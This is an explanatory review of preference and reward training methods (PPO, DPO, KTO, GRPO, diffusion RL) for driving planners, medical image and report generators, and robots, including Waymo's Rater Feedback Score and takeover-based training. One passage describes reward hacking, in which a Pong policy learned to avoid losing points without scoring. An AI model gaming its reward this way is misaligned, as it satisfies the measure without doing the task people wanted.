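# Preference and reward training in autonomous driving, medical imaging and robotics

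## Why imitation is not enough, and how preference and reward training work

Developers build many modern AI systems in two stages. In the first, a model learns to reproduce recorded examples. In the second, called preference and reward training, developers collect judgements of the model's own outputs and adjust the model to produce more of the kind judged better. A judgement can be a person's choice between two outputs, a rating, or a number computed by a program. Most people know the approach from chatbots, but researchers now also use it for self-driving cars, robots, and software that reads or produces medical images.

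A driving planner takes camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's own speed, and outputs a trajectory, which is the sequence of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. A medical report generator takes a scan, often a chest X-ray, and writes the text a radiologist would write about it. A medical image generator makes a synthetic scan from a description. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) attributes this use to strict privacy rules and the scarcity of public scans. A robot policy takes camera images, often with a written instruction, and outputs movements of an arm, a gripper or legs. "Policy" means any trained model that chooses an output, so the planner and the report generator are policies too. Many newer planners and robot policies are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking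 a network already trained on images and text and training it further to output actions.

### Where imitation falls short

The first stage is imitation learning. Developers gather N recorded examples, each pairing an observation o with what an expert did, y, and adjust the parameters θ of the policy π to make the average mismatch small:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

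For a trajectory, the mismatch is usually a distance between planned and recorded positions. For text, and for policies that output their actions as tokens (the word-like units of a language model), it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to the recorded token.

In driving, the errors of imitation accumulate. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the second stage of training for cars, describes a planner that drives slightly off the centre of its lane. The next camera image then differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next plan is a little worse, and the car can end up outside the drivable area. Good drivers rarely get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. The distance measure also gives the same penalty for being half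 a metre too far left as for being half a metre too far right, even with a cyclist on one side, and it can score a path with needless hard braking as well as a smooth one.

Open-loop testing can hide these problems because it scores a plan against recorded data, so the plan has no effect on what comes next. In closed-loop testing, the car carries out the plan, and the next observation depends on it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence. They consider the first version of NAVSIM, the benchmark most driving papers now report, closer to open-loop because the policy plans once and the surrounding traffic does not react. Bench2Drive, which runs in a simulator with reacting traffic, is fully closed-loop. The two benchmarks can rank planners differently. In the results Yang and colleagues collect, the planner EvaDrive scores 94.9 on NAVSIM's computed driver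 score (PDMS) and AutoVLA scores 89.1, but on Bench2Drive EvaDrive has a success rate of 40% and AutoVLA 58%.

Report generators have a different problem, which is that their training loss does not weight words by clinical importance. Suppose the clinical message of a fifty-word chest X-ray report depends on one word, the "no" before "pneumothorax" (air around the lung that can make it collapse). Cross-entropy counts that word as one term in fifty. If the model gives it a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, the word adds 0.69 to the total loss. Raising the model's confidence in the other forty-nine words, most of them in stock phrases, from 95% to about 96.4% lowers the loss as much as raising the probability of "no" to 100%.

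Robot demonstrations tend to show success. An operator who fumbles while steering an arm to pick up a cup usually tries again and keeps the good attempt, so the policy has few examples of what to do after it drops the cup. Some behaviour is also hard to demonstrate at all, for example on a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

One way to correct the policy's drift directly is to let it act and have a teacher supply the right action in each situation it reaches. But the teacher must be able to produce the right action every time. Recognising good behaviour is often easier than producing it, and preference and reward training build on that difference.

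### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from people's choices work with deep neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, and a number called the reward measures how good each result was. This already worked where someone could specify the reward. The paper used people's choices instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. With about 700 choices per task, policies for simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though the human-feedback result for each robot task comes from a single run.

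The more telling demonstrations involved tasks with no written reward. In under an hour, with 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. With about 1,300 comparisons, they taught a car in the racing game Enduro to stay level with the traffic around it for much of an episode, although changes in the background disrupted this.

To turn choices into numbers the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It assumes that each output y for an input x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Writing the preferred output as $y_w$ and the rejected one as $y_l$:

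$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Real raters don't follow this formula exactly, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, counted a tie as half a vote for each option, and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

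The predicted choice between two trajectories depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. This matters for safety because comparisons show which trajectory is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Two paths that both hit the kerb still make a valid preference pair (two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better).

The standard route from pairs to a better policy has two steps. First, developers train a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that takes an input and an output and returns a score, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible:

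$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Then they train the policy to raise that score without moving too far from the imitation-trained model, which serves as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward outputs whose scores are meaningless, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

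The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The current policy produces a batch of outputs. For each choice it made along the way, PPO estimates an advantage A, which is how much better things went than expected. It then makes choices with a positive advantage more probable and the others less, within a limit. If ρ is the probability of a choice under the updated policy divided by its probability when the batch was produced, PPO maximises

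$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

With ε set to 0.2, PPO stops rewarding increases in a good choice's probability once it has risen by 20%, and the policy has to generate a new batch before training can raise it further. To judge whether a choice turned out better than expected, PPO uses a value network that is often as large as the policy itself. A full run therefore involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) says the method requires a lot of computation and is notoriously hard to tune.

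Any learned or computed reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough will find ways to raise the reward without improving the behaviour it was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. In the 2017 experiments, for example, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's current behaviour prevented this, but doing so is more expensive when each comparison needs a radiologist or a physical robot than it is in a video game.

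### Training directly on pairs and on single labels

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective, reward minus KL penalty, and use the fact that its best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the reference with each output's probability scaled up or down by its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice because it runs over every possible output. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

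$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. It needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the Z terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the policy and the reference can supply. Write $r_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an output: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Training the policy to make the recorded choices probable then gives the DPO loss:

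$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

In an example with β = 0.5, the preferred trajectory is a smooth stop and the other is a late one. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Training then raises the log-probability of the smooth stop by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely, and lowers that of the late stop by 1. The expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 1, and the loss drops to −log σ(1) = 0.313. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have more influence on the next update.

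DPO can reach the same loss while making the preferred behaviour less likely. If the log-probability of the smooth stop falls by 1 and that of the late stop falls by 3, the expression is again 1 and the loss is again 0.313. The probability lost by both paths has gone to others that no one compared. In a chat program that might mean an odd sentence, but for a car it is a reason to check what the policy does after training as well as the loss.

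Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue with a much simpler training setup. Driving researchers use the same formula with the imitation-trained planner as the reference, and their methods differ mostly in how they build the preference pairs. The planner learns little from a pair of paths that are equally unremarkable or whose differences don't matter for safety or comfort.

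Often there is no pair. A safety driver takes the wheel, or a radiologist rejects a draft report, and the record holds one output with one verdict. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, works with such labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed its shape from prospect theory, the psychologists' finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point and feel losses more. With $r_\theta$ again as the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, the loss for a single example is

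$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] \ \text{ if the output is good,} \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] \ \text{ if it is bad.}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall. If training makes a good output more likely through a broad change that affects all outputs, $z_0$ also rises and the loss barely changes. The policy therefore has to learn what is specific to good outputs.

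The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, the paper's rule of thumb is to weight each good example ten to fifteen times as heavily as each bad one. On one 7-billion-parameter language model, KTO with up to 90% of the good examples removed still beat DPO on the full set of pairs. On another model, replacing DPO with KTO on the same feedback raised the score on a school-mathematics test from 40.0 to 53.5.

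Applying these results to cars and clinics requires some caution. The experiment discarded good examples, whereas driving logs are short of bad ones, with hours of uneventful road for every takeover. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more weight where avoiding harm matters most. They also prove that an example has almost no influence once the policy rates it extremely high or low. This protects against mislabelled data, but they acknowledge that it can also mean ignoring hard but necessary cases. For example, a rare tumour that the policy consistently misses could look just like a labelling mistake.

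### Scoring candidates against each other

When a program can score any output on the spot, developers do not have to wait for pairs or labels. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, suits this case. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. For each input the policy produces a group of G outputs, a scorer gives each a reward, and the advantage of output i is its reward relative to the group:

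$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the output's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. These advantages go into the same clipped objective that PPO uses, with the KL penalty added to the loss. The group average replaces the value network, so developers have one less large model to train and hold in memory. However, GRPO requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related algorithms, because an output's advantage is meaningful only relative to the other outputs for the same prompt.

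Suppose a planner proposes four trajectories for one junction, and a program scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the top two trajectories more likely and the bottom two less likely. If all four score 0.9, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0 (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The rewards then provide no training signal, and only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the policy back towards its starting point. The same happens if all four trajectories crash and score 0, even though a human watching could point out differences between them.

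Near ties are a bigger problem than exact ties. Scores of 0.901, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.899 give advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because the formula divides by their very small spread. A difference of 0.001, which may be noise in the scorer, then affects the policy as much as the difference between a clean turn and a near miss. Variants that leave out the division avoid this, but their training signal is weak whenever scores are close.

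This problem is common in driving. A planner trained by imitation proposes much the same path each time, and on an ordinary stretch of road all of those paths are fine, so their rewards barely differ. Yang and colleagues describe several remedies: making the planner propose different manoeuvres on purpose, building groups from risky scenes, or giving less weight to groups whose rewards barely vary. None of them can reinforce a manoeuvre that the policy never produces.

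### Rewarding a diffusion policy

PPO, DPO and GRPO all require the probability that the policy assigns to its output. For a model that generates tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities. Many planners and robot policies, and nearly all recent image generators, instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise, $x_T$, and removes it in T steps to produce a trajectory or image, $x_0$. The probability of $x_0$ depends on every denoising path that could have led to it, and the sum over those paths cannot be computed exactly.

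The way round this is to treat each denoising step as a decision. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, set out the correspondence. The state is the half-finished sample $x_t$, together with the step number and the condition c (a text prompt, or for a car the camera images). The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner sample $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the denoising network, and the reward arrives once, at the end, for the finished output. Each step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose centre the network predicts, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute even though the probability of the whole is not. Call that single-step probability $p_t$. A method called DDPO then improves the network by following

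$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_t\Big]$$

Under this formula, training runs the denoising, scores the result, and makes every step along the way more likely in proportion to the score. The same formula trains a planner if $x_0$ is a list of road positions and r falls when the path crosses a kerb. Each step must be random, because a sampler that always takes the same step from the same starting point produces no alternatives to reinforce.

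The weakness is that all the steps share one reward. When a trajectory ends in a collision, the error may lie in an early step that set the overall direction or a late one that settled the details, but the formula penalizes both. Plain DDPO also has no term to keep the network close to its starting point. A related method, DPOK, adds the KL penalty back, and Wu and colleagues recount that its designers reported better images with the penalty than without it. A diffusion version of DPO replaces the exact probability of the output with a computable bound, and a diffusion version of GRPO compares several finished samples generated from different starting noise.

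### From chatbots to cars, and the choice of judge

Preference and reward training was used on language and image models before it spread to driving, medicine and robotics. It began in 2017 on simulated robots and games, and became famous in 2022 when OpenAI used comparisons and PPO to make its language models follow instructions. Image generation came next, and the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied the diffusion version of DPO to their large models. Liu and colleagues counted papers in January 2026 and found that 93.5% of those on aligning language or diffusion models with human preferences were still about language.

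Many assumptions in the borrowed methods come from their origin in chatbots, where a person can read two answers and say which is better. Lane changes are harder to compare because their merits depend on what the other cars do in the following seconds, and on a trade-off between safety, progress and comfort that a single number does not capture. Checking a medical imaging report requires reading the scan, which most people cannot do.

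*DeepSeekMath* provides a useful way to analyse any of these methods by identifying three parts: the source of the outputs, the source of the reward, and the algorithm that uses the reward to change the outputs. The formulas above describe the algorithm, and they work with any judgement they are given. A loss of 0.313 therefore doesn't show whether the preference came from an expert, a tired contractor or a faulty program.

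Researchers disagree mainly about where the reward should come from. Some pay trained people for their judgements. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, for example, uses raters' judgements of driving plans, and other researchers ask radiologists or robot operators. Some compute the reward from simulated collisions and progress for a car, or from the clinical findings in a generated report. Others impose safety as a hard limit because they think it should not be traded against other goals. Human judgement costs more than a computed reward and raters disagree with each other, but a model can learn to score well on a computed reward without doing the task well. A passenger or patient may also want something that neither the experts nor the formula considered.

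## Trained raters' judgements of driving

The argument for human judgement is strongest in rare road situations, where several manoeuvres may be acceptable and the right one may break an ordinary rule. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) make this argument for the robotaxi company Waymo in *WOD-E2E*. They released a dataset of rare events in which trained raters scored several possible paths, and introduced the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which measures how close a planner's path is to those the raters scored highly.

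One of their targets is distance error, the average gap between the planned path and the recorded one. Suppose a box falls off a lorry and the recorded driver steers round it. A planner that brakes smoothly to a stop behind the box has also driven well, but its distance error is large. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between distance error and RFS among 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge. One entry, WayNet, had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower RFS than most of the others.

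Computed scores such as PDMS, by contrast, can misjudge unusual situations. To calculate collisions, a program needs the position and future movement of everything the car might hit, which is impractical for a flock of birds. PDMS also penalizes a car heavily for leaving the road, even where putting two wheels on the verge would avoid a crash. It rewards comfort, which hardly matters when a scooter has just fallen over in front of the car. A person watching the video can take these circumstances into account. Human raters have less of an advantage on an ordinary stretch of road, where software detects other vehicles reliably and leaving the road is nearly always wrong.

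### Finding rare events and choosing paths to rate

Finding such events takes a lot of driving. In one test of their search method, Xu and colleagues started with logs covering 6,391,012 miles. An automatic search combining fixed rules with a multimodal language model cut these to 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the miles driven. The rules rely on labels that Waymo's software had attached to the logs, such as the positions and predicted movements of other road users, so the search could miss events that the software missed.

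The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in eleven categories that include construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or debris on the road. Waymo assigned 2,037 segments to training, 479 to validation and 1,505 to a test set whose ratings it keeps hidden.

Raters judge each segment at a single critical moment. They watch the whole video, decide what the car needed to do, and choose the earliest frame in which the event is visible to the cameras. Waymo also tells them to pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for instance by starting to brake. Planners can use the car's last four seconds of motion as input, and this may partly reveal the right answer. That makes the test a weaker check of whether a planner would have detected the hazard on its own.

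A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and takes a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. Raters choose three paths from this sample, including at least one they consider appropriate and others that show different and possibly worse behaviour. The best of the three never scored below 6 out of 10, the score that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

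The raters see each candidate path drawn into the scene and can move back and forth in time to check it against what the other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car brakes hard on a candidate path, the vehicle behind does not slow down, as it might in real traffic. The raters also know how the event turned out, which a driver at the critical moment would not. They can rate only the manoeuvres that the model proposed.

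### What a fault costs

Each path starts with 10 points, and raters deduct points for faults under five criteria:

| Criterion | Typical fault | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, near miss or other unsafe condition | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including the rules on emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late to events | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
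| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes, or over-reaction to distant objects | 1 |

One safety fault therefore lowers the score as much as two faults of braking or efficiency. A path that passes a cyclist dangerously close but is otherwise perfect scores 8, the same as a path that brakes for no reason and then hesitates at a clear junction. Training on these scores does not train a planner to favour the second path, although the first could kill someone. Across a test set, eliminating needless braking in 100 scenes raises a planner's total score as much as eliminating 50 near misses.

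Serious errors usually violate several criteria at once. A car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing has probably also reacted late and broken the law, which brings the score down to 4. Raters may then deduct more points for the severity of the combined faults, but the written rule allows this only when there is more than one fault. Raters deduct 2 points for a near miss with no other fault, and would deduct the same for a collision if they found nothing else wrong. Both would score 8, well above the minimum for a safe path. PDMS is much stricter on collisions, since one that is the car's fault can reduce the whole score to zero.

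Discretion also makes the ratings depend more on the individual rater. Xu and colleagues do not report how many raters took part or how often two raters gave the same path the same score, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between an 8 and a 6 comes from the driving and how much from the rater.

### From three ratings to a score

A planner's path almost never matches one of the three rated paths exactly, so RFS measures closeness by comparing positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead. A rectangle called the trust region surrounds each rated path's position at those times. For a path that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, the region extends 4 m ahead and behind and 1 m to each side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. These limits shrink at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 metres per second.

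Write $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ for the plan's lengthwise and sideways distance from a rated path, $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ for the limits, and $s_{\text{rater}}$ for the raters' score. The plan then earns

$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\ 0\right\}}$$

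Inside the region the exponent is 0, so the plan receives the full rating. At twice the permitted distance it receives a tenth of the rating. RFS takes the highest of the three results at each of the two times, averages those two values, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose raters gave 8 to a path that starts at 15 metres per second, and the other two rated paths are too far away to affect the score. At 3 seconds the planner's path is inside the region, so it scores the full 8. At 5 seconds it is 10.8 m too far along the road, which is 1.5 times the limit of 7.2 m, so it scores 8 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.53. The average of the two scores is about 5.3.

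The trust regions are wide enough that a safe path and an unsafe one can receive the same score. For example, one rated path might stop just short of a stationary lorry and score 10, while another brakes late, hits the lorry and scores 4. The second path is 3 m further along at 3 seconds and 6 m further along at 5 seconds. A planner that copies it exactly is still inside the first path's trust region, so it receives 10.

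The floor of 4 also gives the same score to a plan that follows a path rated 1 and a plan that no rater has assessed. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the rated paths either stay in lane or change lanes, and a planner that drives fast between the two gets the floor score. A group of sampled paths provides no training signal for GRPO if they all score 4 or all fall within the same trust region.

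To check the measure, Xu and colleagues changed a baseline planner in ways they expected to improve it. Fine-tuning on the rare events raised its RFS from 7.14 to 7.22, adding cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans raised it to 7.39. But RFS is an open-loop measure, so these results do not establish that a planner with a higher RFS would crash less often. The team attributes the choice of an open-loop measure to the cost of realistic sensor simulation.

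### Using the ratings as a reward

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used RFS directly as the reward for a planner. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events. They then trained it with GRPO. For each frame, the model proposed eight paths, and a program computed their RFS from the frame's three rated paths. This stage used only 479 labelled frames and took 12 hours on four graphics processors. Poutine came first on the leaderboard of Waymo's 2025 challenge, with a score of 7.986 on the hidden test set.

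With imitation alone, the model had scored 7.91, enough for second place. Reinforcement learning on the human ratings added about 0.08 on a scale from 4 to 10. That is roughly what Waymo's baseline gained from its extra cameras, and it is a worthwhile improvement from so few labels, but a small change in driving quality. In a separate experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the frames and tested on the other 63. The score on those 63 rose too, and it ended higher when training had also included the Japanese driving.

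AutoVLA, another entry in the challenge, seems to offer a test of whether the choice of reward matters. Its developers started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and also applied GRPO to Waymo's validation segments. They considered the rated frames too few to train on, so they rewarded small distance errors instead. AutoVLA scored about 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped Poutine much more, mainly because its reward matched the measure used in the test. The scores from before and after that stage do not support this:

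| Planner | Reward | RFS before | RFS after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | RFS | 7.91 | 7.986 | 0.08 |
| AutoVLA | Distance error | 7.447 | 7.557 | 0.11 |

Poutine was already 0.46 ahead before either team applied reinforcement learning, and the gap narrowed slightly afterwards. The two planners learned from different recordings and written explanations, with AutoVLA using the nuPlan and nuScenes driving datasets instead of the Japanese one. Poutine also writes out a path as coordinates, whereas AutoVLA picks from a set of 2,048 short movements.

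Poutine has a smaller distance error over five seconds than AutoVLA, 2.74 m against 2.96 m, although AutoVLA was trained to reduce this error. AutoVLA scores slightly higher on the "Spotlight" category of hand-picked difficult scenes, at 6.94 against 6.89. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training the same base model separately with each reward, which neither team did.

### How far 479 rated frames can go

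Waymo has published ratings for only the 479 validation segments, with one frame per segment and three paths per frame, for a total of 1,437 rated paths. Researchers who train on these frames can't also use them to test the result independently, and any frames they hold back make a small test set. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 63 frames has a standard error of about 0.25, three times Poutine's gain. Over the 1,505 hidden test segments, the standard error would be about 0.05. Comparing two planners on the same scenes reduces this noise, but the reduction can't be calculated from published averages.

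Three rated paths also cover only a few of the manoeuvres a car could make. A good manoeuvre that resembles none of them can receive the same score as a crash. More labels per scene would help, but each one takes a trained person's time, and suitable scenes occur in only a few miles of every ten thousand.

Still, imitation alone leaves room for improvement. The recorded drives average an RFS of only 8.13 on the validation set, so a planner that reproduced them perfectly would score about that. Poutine had already reached 8.12 on the same set before any reinforcement learning. Some of the recordings come from Waymo's automated cars, so 8.13 is not a measure of human driving.

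As of October 2026, the highest published score on the hidden test set is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). In that paper's comparison, DriveMA-4B is second with 8.079 and two other planners score just above 8.04, so Poutine is fifth among published methods. The best score has risen by only 0.15 since Poutine.

Seo and Joa used even fewer labelled frames than the Poutine team. They worked with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path in ten steps. Without changing the model, they used 120 rated frames to train small networks that set how strongly the written reasoning influences the path at each step. On 358 other rated frames, this raised the score from 8.236 to 8.303. Fine-tuning the part of the model that produces the path, with the same kind of reward, lowered the score to 8.191. These differences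 are small, and the team used the same 358 frames to choose the best of four versions of the small networks. Still, the result suggests that a hundred or so ratings are better used to adjust a good planner than to retrain it.

One response to the shortage is to train an automatic judge on human comparisons, as DriveCritic did. Another is to collect the judgements that drivers already make when they take the wheel.

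### Driver takeovers as preference pairs

When a safety driver takes over, the driver's action is presumably better than what the car was about to do. If the log records both actions, they form a preference pair without anyone having to rate them. Takeovers happen where the driving policy is failing, so the two actions are likely to differ in ways that matter for safety.

Companies rarely publish their takeover logs, so Liu, Gao and colleagues simulated takeovers in *TakeAD* (2025). Their "expert driver" is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact position of every vehicle from the CARLA simulator. It runs alongside the planner and takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the planner's by more than a set amount. The team discarded the few takeovers in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

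Training then alternates between two stages. In the first, the planner imitates the expert's actions, mixed with its original training data. This is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, the standard form of correction by a teacher. In the second, the expert's action becomes the preferred output $y_w$ and the planner's own most probable action becomes the rejected one, $y_l$. The loss is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model:

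$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\big) + \log \sigma(-\gamma)$$

The margin γ pushes the planner towards a clear preference for the expert's action, and the last term sets the loss to zero once that action is the planner's first choice. With β and γ both set to 0.1, as in the paper, the loss is about 0.098 when the expert's action has a probability of 10% and the rejected action has a probability of 60%. Because Liu and colleagues build the pairs from the planner's latest predictions, training skips mistakes that the planner no longer makes.

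Four rounds produced nearly 27,000 samples, far more than Waymo's 1,437 rated paths, although samples from the same takeover are closely related. On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, the planner's driving score (route completion reduced by penalties for infractions) rose from 61.82 to 71.39 out of 100, and its success rate from 25% to 41%. The gains stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which detects traffic lights but does not distinguish red from green.

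Imitating the takeovers alone raised the driving score to 63.64, preference training alone raised it to 63.44, and the two together raised it to 65.85. Adding preference training to imitation therefore added about 2 points to the score, and it increased the success rate from 30% to 35%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but does not suppress bad ones, while preference training alone is limited because the planner is not yet capable enough in these situations.

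Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, later pointed out a weakness in this approach in *Learning from Mistakes*. The expert takes over only after the mistake has happened, so the planner learns to escape from danger but not to avoid it. The group therefore also trains on the second before each takeover. No expert action exists for that second, so they label it with a written instruction, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". This works because their planner, TakeVLA, generates a text description of its next action before it produces a path, and changes to that text affect the path.

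They also object that preference training only fits the planner to what the expert did, so they reconstruct each takeover as a two-second simulation and let the planner try alternatives with GRPO. TakeVLA reached a driving score of 89.72 on Bench2Drive, 4.93 above the planner it started from, and its average time to collision was 11.76% longer. It scored much higher than TakeAD mostly because it started from a stronger planner. The reward in these simulations is the negative distance from the expert's path, with a penalty of 30 for each time step in collision. The training therefore again measures driving by its distance from a single path, which was Waymo's main complaint about existing measures.

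Both takeover studies show that corrections can improve a planner when the corrector is consistent and nearly always right. PDM-Lite, which intervenes according to fixed rules, scores 96.25 on the same benchmark. Gao and colleagues say they chose it over people for its consistency, quality and ease of running at scale. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work with human drivers, who intervene at different moments and for different reasons.

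Some records of real interventions exist. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, takes its labels from what internal test users of production vehicles did at the controls, with manual checks for quality. Such data reflects real human choices, but the reason for a choice can be hard to determine. A driver may brake because of a hazard, because the ride feels uncomfortable, or because the car drives differently from how they would. The car's path up to that moment might have been safe, but this can't be checked because the driver intervened.

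## Clinicians' judgements of medical images and reports

Most adults can tell from a video that a car passed too close to a cyclist, but few people can tell that a synthetic blood cell has the wrong kind of nucleus. The usual automatic measures of image quality don't reliably detect such errors either, because they contain no clinical knowledge. An image can score well on them and still show a cell that could not exist. A report can also read fluently but leave out a finding that should change the patient's treatment.

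Clinicians can also notice when the reference data is wrong. In *CF-Seg* (2025), two radiologists compared lung outlines on chest X-rays without knowing where each came from. One outline was a "silver standard" label from the CheXMask dataset, and the other came from the new CF-Seg method. The radiologists slightly favoured CheXMask on healthy X-rays, but preferred CF-Seg more than 70% of the time when fluid had collected around the lungs. A reward based on similarity to CheXMask would have penalized many of the outlines the radiologists preferred.

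### A pathologist's labels for synthetic cells

The most complete test of training on such judgements is still *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a diffusion model to generate 64×64-pixel images of single bone marrow cells of 16 types. Identifying these types is a key step in diagnosing blood cancers. The training set had 128 real images of each type, and the test set had another 32 of each.

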